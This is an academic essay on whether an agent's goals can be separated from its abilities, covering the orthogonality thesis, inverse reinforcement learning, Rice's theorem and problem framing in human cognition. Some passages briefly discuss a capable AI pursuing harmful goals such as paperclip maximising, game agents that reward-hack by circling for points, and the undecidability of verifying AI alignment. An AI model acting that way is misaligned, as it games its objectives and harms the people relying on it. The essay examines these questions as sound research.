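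Dung also argues that internalism would not help the realist even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and be entirely unmoved by it. A strict internalist accepts that such a person could exist, but holds that the professor's "you ought to" does not express a genuine moral judgment, because the motivation is missing. A machine might similarly write outstanding papers on ethics and then turn everybody into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its papers contained no sincere judgments, which Dung says "is not comforting".

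A realist can answer that the professor has failed to understand something, and that this is a failure of intellect. Bostrom anticipated this reply, noting that an agent might lack some faculty needed to comprehend moral facts fully and still be superb at prediction and planning. The professor also answers every question correctly, including questions about which problems deserve attention and to whom they matter, so any understanding the professor lacks can't be the ability to reach correct answers. Reason may well be able to discover what matters, whether to patients, to number theorists or from no particular point of view, but an agent could still make that discovery and not care.

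### Goals and the growth of ability

All these replies concern agents that are already intelligent. The case for separation is less secure when we consider how agents become intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge and values vary independently, and argues that evolution did not produce such independence. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". The point about decision theory is fair, and it also applies to the corridor, where the separate slots are an assumption. The evolutionary argument describes how animals acquired their abilities, but leaves open whether an engineer could produce the same abilities to serve a different goal.

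The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, in machines as well as in humans. The cognitive deficits of psychopaths suggest such a connection. If it holds, one could not easily remove the moral capacity without damaging the other. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible, but it would mean that systems with broad intelligence and no moral sensitivity are hard to produce.

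Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train the same kind of system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare, and the system will pursue a badly chosen reward as competently as a good one. Programs trained on video games have ended up moving in circles indefinitely because circling collected points, which took skill but made no sense as a way to play. These skills are narrow, however, and Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

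There is some reason to doubt that the goal is a separate input to cognition. An agent that gets its full reward for standing still will never learn chess, however long it trains. The training goal therefore helps determine which abilities develop, even if the learning algorithm stays the same. A defender of separation can reply that one could train a system on demanding goals first and then give it a trivial one. This is easy in the corridor example, because the reward function and the planner are written separately. It is harder in a neural network, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers together and doesn't mark any part of the result as the goal.

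## Whether behaviour reveals a goal distinct from an ability

Even if nothing inside a trained network is marked as its goal, an observer might hope to infer the goal from what the network does, as people do with one another. *Inverse reinforcement learning* treats this as a mathematical problem, which is to find the reward function behind a given behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, meant it for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving a machine a reward to pursue. Both uses require the observer to tell an agent's goal apart from its skill at reaching it.

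### Three explanations of a cup of coffee

Suppose somebody always takes coffee when offered coffee or tea. The obvious explanation is that they like coffee better and know how to get what they like, but at least two others fit:

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent coffee lover | 1 | 0 | takes the higher reward |
| Perverse tea lover | 0 | 1 | takes the lower reward |
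| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | takes coffee whatever the rewards |

Further observation helps less than one might expect in telling whether a person who chooses coffee wants coffee, or wants tea and is bad at getting it. If the person pays extra for coffee, they may still want tea, and may also want to lose money but be just as bad at losing it on every other occasion. If the person says "I love coffee", that is more behaviour to explain. Yet the explanations disagree about whether coffee, tea or neither would be good for the person.

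An observer can measure how capable a person is by choosing an outcome and seeing how well the person achieves it. For example, someone who always comes back with coffee is excellent at getting coffee and hopeless at getting tea. But the person's behaviour doesn't show which outcome matters to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is general. They consider an agent with policy π in a Markov decision process without its reward function. A planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies, so it represents all the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function R explain the agent if p(R) = π. The observer knows the world and the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

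The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove it, take the planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so even complete knowledge of the behaviour does not exclude any reward function. To rule out this planner (the rule-follower in the table) because it hardly plans, one must assume something about how the agent plans, and the observations do not supply that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

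The ambiguity can lead to large mistakes by anyone who wants to help the agent. Whatever the helper does, some reward function fits all of the agent's behaviour and makes the helper's shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have many explanations for the same data and prefer the simplest, and "likes coffee" certainly sounds simpler than "likes tea and unfailingly avoids it". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", then yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Unfortunately, anyone who has the policy can build three *degenerate* pairs from it in a few extra lines:

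| Planner | Reward | The coffee drinker, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| returns the policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | has a habit and no preference |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else | wants only to do what they in fact do |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else | wants to do anything else, and always fails |

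All three are close to the minimum length. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

Every sensible explanation of behaviour also has an opposite, which replaces the reward R with −R and has the planner reverse the sign of any reward before using it. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is at most a few symbols longer. For example, a woman who wants to be healthy but occasionally gives in to temptation could instead be described as wanting to be ill but being very bad at making herself ill.

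These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express such operations briefly. As with the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, one can invent a language that expresses the preferred answer in a single symbol.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation of a human being is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and a full account would need to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about it.

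This part of the case is weaker. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might use the person's actual goals and planning habits. The degenerate pairs would then be longer than the sensible one, because they contain the policy, but only slightly. If a mirror image is three bits longer, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each bit makes it only eight times less likely, and another reasonable language might reverse the order. Such a difference is weak evidence of whether someone wants to be healthy or ill.

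### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what can be learned by reading an agent's program instead of watching the agent. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single procedure can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, by reduction from the halting problem, a close relative of Turing's question about circle-free machines. Suppose a detector exists for the property "answers 'coffee' to every offer". Take any program x and any input w, and write a new program that responds to every offer by first running x on w and then, if x stops, printing "coffee". The new program has the property if x stops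 on w, and otherwise it never answers. The detector could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which no procedure can do. The same construction works for other properties, with the roles reversed if a program that never answers already has the property.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI and shows that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether that system will always satisfy a given objective. If wanting coffee were only a matter of behaving in a certain way, no general procedure could determine whether any given program wanted coffee either.

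The word "general" matters here as much as it did for Turing. One can easily verify that a one-line program that prints "coffee" always does so. A procedure may also work for a restricted class of programs, or for all programs if it may sometimes answer "don't know". Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not cover traits that depend on how a machine computes, such as the number of states in its table, which anyone can count. Other traits of this kind are undecidable even though the theorem does not cover them. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a ChatGPT that took a year over every reply would seem less intelligent. Fox discusses traits that people might want machines to have, but the same distinction applies to a machine's own desires.

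Rice's theorem is much weaker evidence that desires are hidden than it may appear. It applies equally to abilities. No general procedure can tell whether a program adds correctly, but that is no reason to think adding is a mysterious inner state. The theorem also cannot simply be added to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If two programs can behave identically and want different things, then wanting is not a property of inputs and outputs, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

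### Assuming how people choose

Researchers who infer rewards in practice usually assume a planner. A common choice is *noisy rationality*, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If somebody chooses coffee over tea three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so coffee's value is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than tea's. The assumption rules out a perverse tea lover who usually chooses coffee, because it makes better options more likely.

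The values could still be 1.1 and 0, or −98.9 and −100, so the person may enjoy both drinks or detest both. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this ambiguity arises because behaviour depends only on the differences in value between the available actions. A convention, such as fixing the reward for one action at 0, can select a single reward from all those that fit, but it provides no evidence about what the person wants.

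When choices have later consequences, behaviour can leave more about the reward undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, when the world and a noisily rational planner are both known, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number that can be attached freely to each state, however much data there is. In the corridor from the previous section, the agent earns 1 for entering cell 5, and γ is 0.9. We can adjust the reward for every step by subtracting the value of the cell the agent leaves and adding 0.9 times the value of the cell it enters, counting cell 5 as 0. A step right from the middle now earns 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. The last step, into cell 5, earns 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A step left from the middle earns 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.81 = −0.171. The adjusted reward contains no prize, only a penalty for each attempt to go left, but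 an agent with this reward behaves exactly like one pursuing the prize.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to very general state and action spaces, where the reward is unique except for potentials and for changes in states the agent never reaches. Further assumptions about the reward can narrow the choice. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy and looks for one with a simple structure, such as few nonzero entries. In the corridor, that assumption would favour the prize, which needs one nonzero entry, over the aversion, which needs four. A preference for simplicity can therefore help to choose a reward once the planner is fixed, though it could not identify the planner.

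Observing the agent in several environments can also help. Suppose the agent moves by pressing buttons marked "left" and "right", and someone swaps the wires. An agent that wants the prize will learn to press "left", whereas one that dislikes the left button will keep pressing "right", even though this now moves it away from the prize. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the transition probabilities differ enough between environments (they must be linearly independent), an inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if it is not fully identified.

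But this works only for an observer who knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do everywhere, so a new environment adds nothing, and a perverse tea lover can be as perverse in fifty cafés as in one. A wrong assumption about how the agent plans leads the observer to infer the wrong goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, warn of this danger in systems that learn from human feedback, and test whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in the way the model assumes.

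People manage to judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) denies that the theorem leads to radical scepticism and considers how few of these assumptions a machine might need. In the hopeful case, a handful of labelled examples of biases would teach it enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the bad case, biases and preferences are too hard to separate for this to work. When an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, the effect may look very much like a taste, and people who write about preferences assume their readers already know what a preference is.

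### Interpretation and mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the assumption of rationality part of what it means to have a desire. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict its behaviour on that basis. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his view that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, no hidden fact could make the coffee drinker a perverse tea lover. The explanation that the person wants coffee is right because it makes their conduct rational, and wanting coffee consists of nothing more than that.

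This explains why nobody takes the perverse tea lover seriously. It also weakens the idea that a goal is a separate part of an agent, since goals and beliefs become features of the best overall interpretation, and several interpretations may be equally good. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a dog near unattended food is predictable because its drives are fairly obvious, whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and there may be no truth about which of several similar attributions is correct.

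Another reply is to examine the agent's internal workings. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his were even stronger. Alice calls. She may want to win his money, in which case she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, in which case she might estimate it from his confident manner and call if it is *below* one half. The move is the same, but reading Alice's program would show which goal she has, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, which the label alone does not prove. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs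 and desires.

Inspection can also show whether an agent has a separate goal. The corridor planner could be replaced by a list of four instructions, "go right" for each of the first four cells. Both agents would walk right from every cell, so no record of their walks could distinguish them. But a programmer can turn the planner round by moving its reward to the other end of the corridor. The list contains no reward, so the programmer would have to rewrite each instruction that should change. Dennett might attribute the same desire to both agents, but only the planner stores a goal apart from its ability. A split may therefore exist even when behaviour cannot reveal it, and the formula p(R) does not show that one exists. For people, the relevant evidence would have to come from the brain, for instance from injuries that impair the setting of goals but spare the skills for reaching them.

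## How an unclear situation becomes a defined problem

Somebody had already chosen the cells, moves and prize in the agent's corridor. A couple who feel cramped in their flat also have a difficulty, but they have no list of moves and no way to test whether it is over. *Framing* means turning an unclear situation like theirs into a problem with stated objects, moves and a test of success. A good theory of capability will cover framing if it is just more problem solving. But if framing depends on what matters to the couple, significance plays a part before they start solving the problem.

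### What the experimenter supplies

The standard account of problem solving comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, and Allen Newell, whose principle of rationality takes goals as given. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they proposed that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching a *problem space*. Ohlsson's *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) describes its three parts: a mental representation of the situation, a goal, and the actions the person is willing to consider. Each action leads from one state of the situation to another. The person chooses actions by rules of thumb, imagines the results, and returns to an earlier state when the results look bad. A solution is a series of actions that reaches the goal.

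Öllinger and Goel (2010) work through the Tower of Hanoi in *Problem Solving*. Three discs sit on peg A, the largest at the bottom, and the player has to get them all to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *Means-ends analysis* compares the present state with the goal and looks for a move that reduces the difference. If something blocks that move, clearing it becomes a subgoal. The large disc has to reach C, but the medium disc is on top of it, with the small disc above that. So the small disc goes to C, the medium disc goes to B, and the small disc then goes on top of the medium one, which frees the large disc to move to C. Three more moves finish the job. Most people start by putting the small disc on B, because they want to keep C clear for the large one, and then have to undo some of their work.

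Newell and Simon's program, the General Problem Solver, used this method. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists five things the program needs before it can start: a test for the goal, terms for describing states, a set of moves with the conditions for using them, a set of differences to look for, and a table that links each difference to the moves that reduce it. People wrote all five, much as the instructions in most laboratory studies tell participants how the discs are arranged, which moves are legal and what counts as finished. Participants still have to understand the instructions. By 1973 Simon and John Hayes had a program that could read simple puzzles in English and build a problem space from them, but the text it read already described the start, the moves and the goal.

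Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, objects that the usual definition of a problem leaves out what is wrong with the starting state and why reaching the goal would help. In a toy world of blocks, a planner treats the order "put A on B", which is a mere puzzle, the same way as an order to put a pyramid on top of a house of blocks to keep the rain out. If somebody stretched a tarpaulin over the building site, the planner would still try to place the pyramid, because the rain is not part of its problem. Cox would count something as a problem for an agent only if it threatens to limit which goals the agent can achieve or which actions it can take. The agent would then explain the threat and form a goal that removes it. This definition includes significance, and specifies for whom the problem matters, by relying on goals that the agent already has or may come to have.

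### Simon's case that framing is nothing new

Simon knew that the experimenter usually frames the problem, but he argued in the same 1973 paper that a machine could do this with the methods it already had. He first listed six features of a *well-structured* problem, then considered an architect designing an original house, a task that has none of them.

| A well-structured problem has | Designing a house |
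|---|---|
| a definite test for any solution, which a machine could apply | no such test exists at the start |
| a space containing the start, the goal and every state the solver may consider | the architect may think of a dome, an A-frame or a house of ice |
| a representation of the possible moves | work may begin with the floor plan, the façade or a list of needs |
| room for anything the solver may learn about the problem | unforeseen materials and ideas keep turning up |
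| an accurate account of what actions do to the world | doors stick, foundations settle and roofs leak |
| all this at a practicable cost in computing and searching | some relevant knowledge surfaces late, almost by accident |

In Simon's example, the client gives the architect a budget and a few facts about the family. The rest comes largely from the architect's memory and reference books. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind roofing and utilities, and utilities bring to mind heating. Heating reminds the architect that the rooms must stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. The architect now has a small, well-structured problem. Simon therefore describes two alternating processes. An ordinary problem solver works on the current piece, and a recognition process responds to features of the unfinished design by retrieving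 further requirements, subgoals and options, which change the problem space.

Simon thought this happened even in domains with clear rules. A chess player faces a defined problem at each move but keeps redefining it over the game, and someone proving a theorem may borrow an analogy from outside the formal system. He wrote that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that the only well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. On this view, the boundary between the two kinds is vague, and a machine needs a large memory and ways to search it, but no new kind of process, to handle ill-structured problems.

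Some critics said that the real work lies in giving a problem its structure. Simon repeated a reply he had made with Newell, that if the critics were right, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the problem space for the rest. Yet a player who has known the rules of chess for twenty years still finds the next game hard. This shows that solving is real work, which few people doubt, but not that structuring is the same work. Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring.

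His account explains a routine commission well. It is less convincing about where framings come from, since someone had already chosen 70 degrees as the answer to how warm people like their homes. Ohlsson recalls that Newell and Simon themselves urged their colleagues in the early 1970s to find out where problem spaces come from. Forty years later, he still thought their theory "seriously incomplete" on this point.

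*Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) includes finding and reformulating goals among the processes that design requires. People planning a house can recall more requirements from memory, but the couple in the cramped flat may be better off removing a wall or storing their furniture, and they may not think of either option by recalling what they associate with the word "house". Some people with frontal brain injuries solve puzzles normally but fail at open-ended design. This is hard for Simon to explain if the two tasks differ only in how much knowledge they draw on.

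Simon's second example creates a further difficulty. He quotes a British official, Sir Oswyn Murray, on how the Navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments contributed guns, engines, armour and other parts, and each had a fairly well-defined task. When their requirements conflicted, a conference had to find the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value. Simon's two processes can produce the conflicting requirements and search for designs that satisfy most of them. But to decide whether to sacrifice armour for speed, the conference also had to know the ship's purpose, which came from the Sea Lords.

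### The board with two missing corners

The following puzzle is a stricter test of framing, because the question is fixed and can be answered in one line once it is framed well. Psychology Today traces it to the philosopher Max Black's *Critical Thinking* (1946). Two opposite corner squares are removed from an eight-by-eight chequerboard. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62 squares?

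Most people start laying dominoes, on paper or in their heads. Every attempt fails, but each failure rules out only one arrangement. Counting the squares by colour gives a shorter answer. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and can't cover this board.

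A computer can check every possibility on a board this small, but this becomes impractical as the board grows. John McCarthy offered the puzzle in 1964 as a challenge to programs that prove theorems, suspecting it would be hard for them. In 2001, Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis confirmed his suspicion for resolution, a standard method of mechanical proof, in which the shortest proof grows exponentially with the size of the board. The colour argument covers every board with an even number of squares on each side without getting longer. Marijn Heule and colleagues published a different short argument in 2019, in a stronger proof system, so colouring is not the only good framing.

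The colours also change what the solver is looking for. Someone laying dominoes has a clear test of success, 31 dominoes in place, but no arrangement can pass it. To finish, the solver has to look instead for a proof that no such arrangement exists. The solver acquires new objects (the two sets of squares), new moves (counting) and a new test at the same time, although the wording of the question stays the same.

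Craig Kaplan and Simon used this puzzle in a 1990 study of insight. One of their early volunteers, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked at it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. In the main experiment, they gave each group one of four boards: a blank one, one in the usual two colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" printed on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints, and the other two groups fell in between. The words make it easier to notice that neighbouring squares differ, without showing how to prove anything, and bread and butter have the further advantage of being a familiar pair.

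Kaplan and Simon held that people who get stuck start to search for a new problem space, and that noticing what stays the same across failures is a good way to find one. In the mutilated checkerboard problem, people try to cover a board missing two opposite corners with 31 dominoes. Anyone who places 30 has two squares left over, which are always the same colour, and a person who notices this is close to proving that the board can't be covered. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls Kaplan and Simon's position the "nothing special" view, on which insight problems are hard only because their search spaces are huge or poorly defined. *What makes an insight problem?* treats their study as an exception to the poor record of information-processing theories in explaining insight.

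This is a mechanism for changing a frame, and it supports Simon's claim that framing can be a search. The experiment supports that claim less strongly, because the researchers partly framed the problem when they chose which feature to print on the board. Many features stay the same across failures, including the number of squares left over and the shape of the dominoes, and the solver has to pick the one that helps.

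The Gestalt psychologists, a rival tradition in the first half of the twentieth century, called the decisive step *restructuring*. Max Wertheimer asked people for the area of a triangle with a right angle between two equal sides of length s. Many try the formula with base and height, but anyone who turns the triangle and sees half a square gets s × s / 2 at once. Restructuring also describes the chequerboard well, though Ohlsson complains that the theory lacks an exact account of how a bad structure turns into a better one.

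Knowledge helps people frame a problem. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports a study in which chess players solved the chequerboard puzzle faster than other people, and felt more certainty but less surprise and pleasure. The two groups did equally well on a coin puzzle, where knowing chess was no use. This fits Simon's view that recognition draws on memory, and it suggests that the chess players already knew a useful framing rather than having a general talent for framing.

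### Choosing a simpler picture

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, have made one part of framing precise. A person who crosses a crowded room does not think about every piece of furniture. Ho and colleagues call the simplified picture that the person plans with a *construal*, and give it a score:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". The construal c is the set of obstacles the person takes into account, and π_c is the best plan for a world that contains only those obstacles. U(π_c) is how well this plan turns out in the real world, which still contains the ignored obstacles. C(c) is the mental effort c requires, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of obstacles in c.

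Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and a plan loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle the planner considers. Someone who ignores all seven obstacles plans a route that runs into a wall and gets stuck. Considering one obstacle gives a route that reaches the goal in 16 steps and scores −16 − 1 = −17. Considering the right two gives a 13-step route and a score of −13 − 2 = −15. Considering all seven gives the same route but a score of −13 − 7 = −20. The best picture of the maze therefore includes two obstacles and wrongly treats the other five as absent.

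In their first experiment, 161 people steered a blue dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings followed the model's predictions. To test whether people were just remembering whatever lay near their route, the researchers built mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route still affected the choice of route. They showed 78 people two possible positions for an obstacle and asked which was the real one. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were.

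Two control groups helped to separate the effects of planning from those of seeing and moving. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, making the same moves without planning them. The construal model still improved the predictions for the planners after the researchers allowed for what these groups remembered. The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, including ordinary search and distance from the route. On each of nine measures, removing the construal model worsened the fit the most or second most.

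People do adjust their picture of a task to what they are trying to do, but this doesn't explain how they find a good picture. To get their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer solve the maze for every possible set of obstacles, so simplifying one planning problem meant solving 128. They say that this procedure doesn't describe how people think. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out the paradox that scoring a simplified picture exactly requires looking at the full task, and so takes more computation than planning with everything included.

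In their alternative, people build the picture as they plan. A person imagines a step towards the goal, looks at what lies just ahead, stores any obstacle there and imagines the next step. Obstacles that have not been used for a while may fade from memory. Chen and colleagues tested this model on data from the maze experiments. In two versions, where people saw an obstacle only when they moved the mouse over it, the new model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. In a memory experiment the two models performed almost equally well, at 0.95 for the new one and 0.93 for the older one. The new model is probably closer to what people do in mazes, and it usually stores fewer obstacles.

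Both models would fail on the chequerboard because they only select which elements of a given scene to keep, and the dominoes puzzle needs one that isn't listed, the balance between the two colours of squares. Someone who imagines laying dominoes will notice edges and gaps, but will never be led to count colours. The models also fix the goal and the available moves in advance. Ho and colleagues state that the simplified task has the same utility function as the original, so a person who ignores a wall must still treat the far corner of the maze as worth reaching.

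Observers can also use the model in reverse, to infer goals from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses it to estimate what people tend to overlook, such as ice. Someone who walks onto the ice may be able to plan and not want to slip, but have left the ice out of their mental picture of the situation.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, go further towards a model that can add elements to a representation. They score each new element by how much it expands what the agent could later model and plan for. In one of their experiments, a language model proposes new categories and actions for a planning program, and the program keeps those that let it reach goals it could not reach before. The resulting vocabularies were smaller than those of rival systems and worked better on new tasks, but lost both advantages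 when the researchers removed the score. A program can therefore supply part of the problem space that people used to write for the General Problem Solver.

Dai and colleagues also gave 70 people a set of flasks with hidden causal links and let them choose a coarse, medium or fine view of the flasks at each step. The fine view distinguished more values but was noisier. People chose the medium view 43 per cent of the time, the fine view 38 per cent and the coarse view 19 per cent, and they moved towards the medium view with practice. Those who used it more reached more of their goals, but the correlation was only 0.24, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. In both experiments, a representation's value depends on the goals it helps to reach. The planning program's score adds up improvements over a sample of goals, all weighted equally, so it measures how useful a vocabulary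 is in general but does not reflect how much anyone cares about each goal.

### Students who set up their own still lifes

Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, two psychologists at the University of Chicago, tried to observe people framing problems that nobody had set for them. In a study reported in *The Creative Vision* (1976), 31 male students from the School of the Art Institute of Chicago were each shown a table with 27 objects, including a velvet hat, a brass horn and a glass prism. Working one at a time, each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on a second table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Artists and critics who knew nothing about how the students had worked then judged the drawings.

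Students who had explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings that the judges found more original. Exploration was much less related to craftsmanship. About seven years later, many of the students had given up art, but those who had scored high on exploration were more likely to be succeeding as artists. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels still found a modest link after about 18 years.

These results are limited evidence that finding problems and solving them are different skills. The sample is small and comes from one school, which had already selected its students for their drawing, so they may differ too little in skill for any link with craftsmanship to show. A student who picks unusual objects will also draw an unusual picture, which a judge may well call original, so the measures of object choice and originality partly overlap. Handling many objects might reflect enthusiasm, which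 could by itself keep somebody in an insecure profession. Success as an artist also depends on dealers and critics.

The researchers had also partly defined the problem by supplying the objects, the pencils and the instruction to draw. They left open what the drawing should be about and when it was good enough. This makes the study relevant to significance, because no test could show that a student had chosen the wrong objects. Whether his choice was worth making depended first on what interested him and later on what interested the art world.

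### Looking for what one does not know

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an argument that nobody can do what these students did. Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people have no need to inquire if they know what they are looking for, and cannot begin if they don't.

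Socrates answers that the soul already possesses the knowledge and only has to recollect it. To demonstrate this, he asks an uneducated slave boy for a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy tries sides of four feet, which give 16 square feet, and then three feet, which give nine. He can see that neither is the eight he needs. With the help of Socrates' drawings and questions, he eventually accepts the square built on the diagonal of the original.

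Whether or not the boy was recollecting, he could reject wrong answers before he had the right one, because he knew what area the square must have. Simon answered Meno along these lines in the 1970s, arguing that a person can have a test for a solution without having the solution. Turing's searches for "a number n such that" some condition holds have the same form. This answer resolves the paradox for every problem that comes with a test. It doesn't help the architect, who has no test at first, and it would have misled the people laying dominoes, because no arrangement could pass their test.

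In *Problem Solving* (1957), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain how inquiry begins before a test exists. He held that "to see a problem is a definite addition to knowledge". Seeing a problem means surmising that something hidden is there to find, and the surmise can be true or false. For example, a rat will not start looking for the sign that marks the right door until it has grasped that one of the doors has food behind it.

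Polanyi compares concentrating on something unknown to trying to recall a forgotten name. People cannot say the name, but they can reject wrong ones, and they sometimes feel close to remembering it. They treat everything they do know as clues to what is missing. He thought that a mathematician treats the data of a problem as clues to the unknown in the same way, guided by a sense of getting closer. Without that sense, guesses would be hopeless even if they followed the best rules.

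Polanyi relied on anecdotes and introspection, but later experiments bear on both halves of his claim. In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two groups of three words. One group, such as "playing, credit, report", had a common associate ("card"), while the other had none. Even when people could not find the associate, they picked the group that had one more often than chance, so they could apparently sense that a solution existed before they had it. The evidence that people can sense themselves getting closer to a solution is weaker. When Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every few seconds how near they felt to an answer, the ratings rose steadily for algebra problems but hardly moved for insight problems until people found the answer.

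Bowers's participants did have a test, since they knew what would count as a common associate. Polanyi's answer explains how someone without a test can begin a search, but it cannot guarantee that the person has sensed a real solution. Polanyi treats whether a hidden answer is worth having as a further judgment. He says that someone choosing a research problem must guess how hard it will be, compare this with their own and their collaborators' ability, and estimate whether the solution would be worth the talent, labour and money.

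Polanyi also insists that "nothing is a problem or discovery in itself". A chess problem means nothing to a chimpanzee and may not puzzle a master, who sees the solution without effort. It is a problem only for a player whose ability roughly matches it. Whether something is a problem therefore depends on the person, but Polanyi does not distinguish the person's ability from their interest. The chess problem is not a problem for the master because it is too easy, whereas someone who could solve it with effort but finds chess pointless lacks only the interest.

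### What a model of framing needs

The chequerboard shows that a model of framing must be able to add to a description, because leaving details out can never introduce the two colours. Additions can come from memory or from patterns in repeated failures. Because endless additions are possible in any situation, the model also needs a way to tell which are promising before it has found the solution. Bowers's participants could do this to a small extent with groups of words. The model must also be able to replace its test of success, which neither the General Problem Solver nor the maze models can do.

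Inventing objects and moves for a fixed question is part of capability. A system that finds the colours for itself is better at reaching answers than one that needs "bread" and "butter" printed on the squares. Switching from a search for a covering to a search for a proof is also part of capability, since the original question determines whether the switch was right. Theories that start from a finished problem space therefore leave out part of capability, and this omission has nothing to do with importance.

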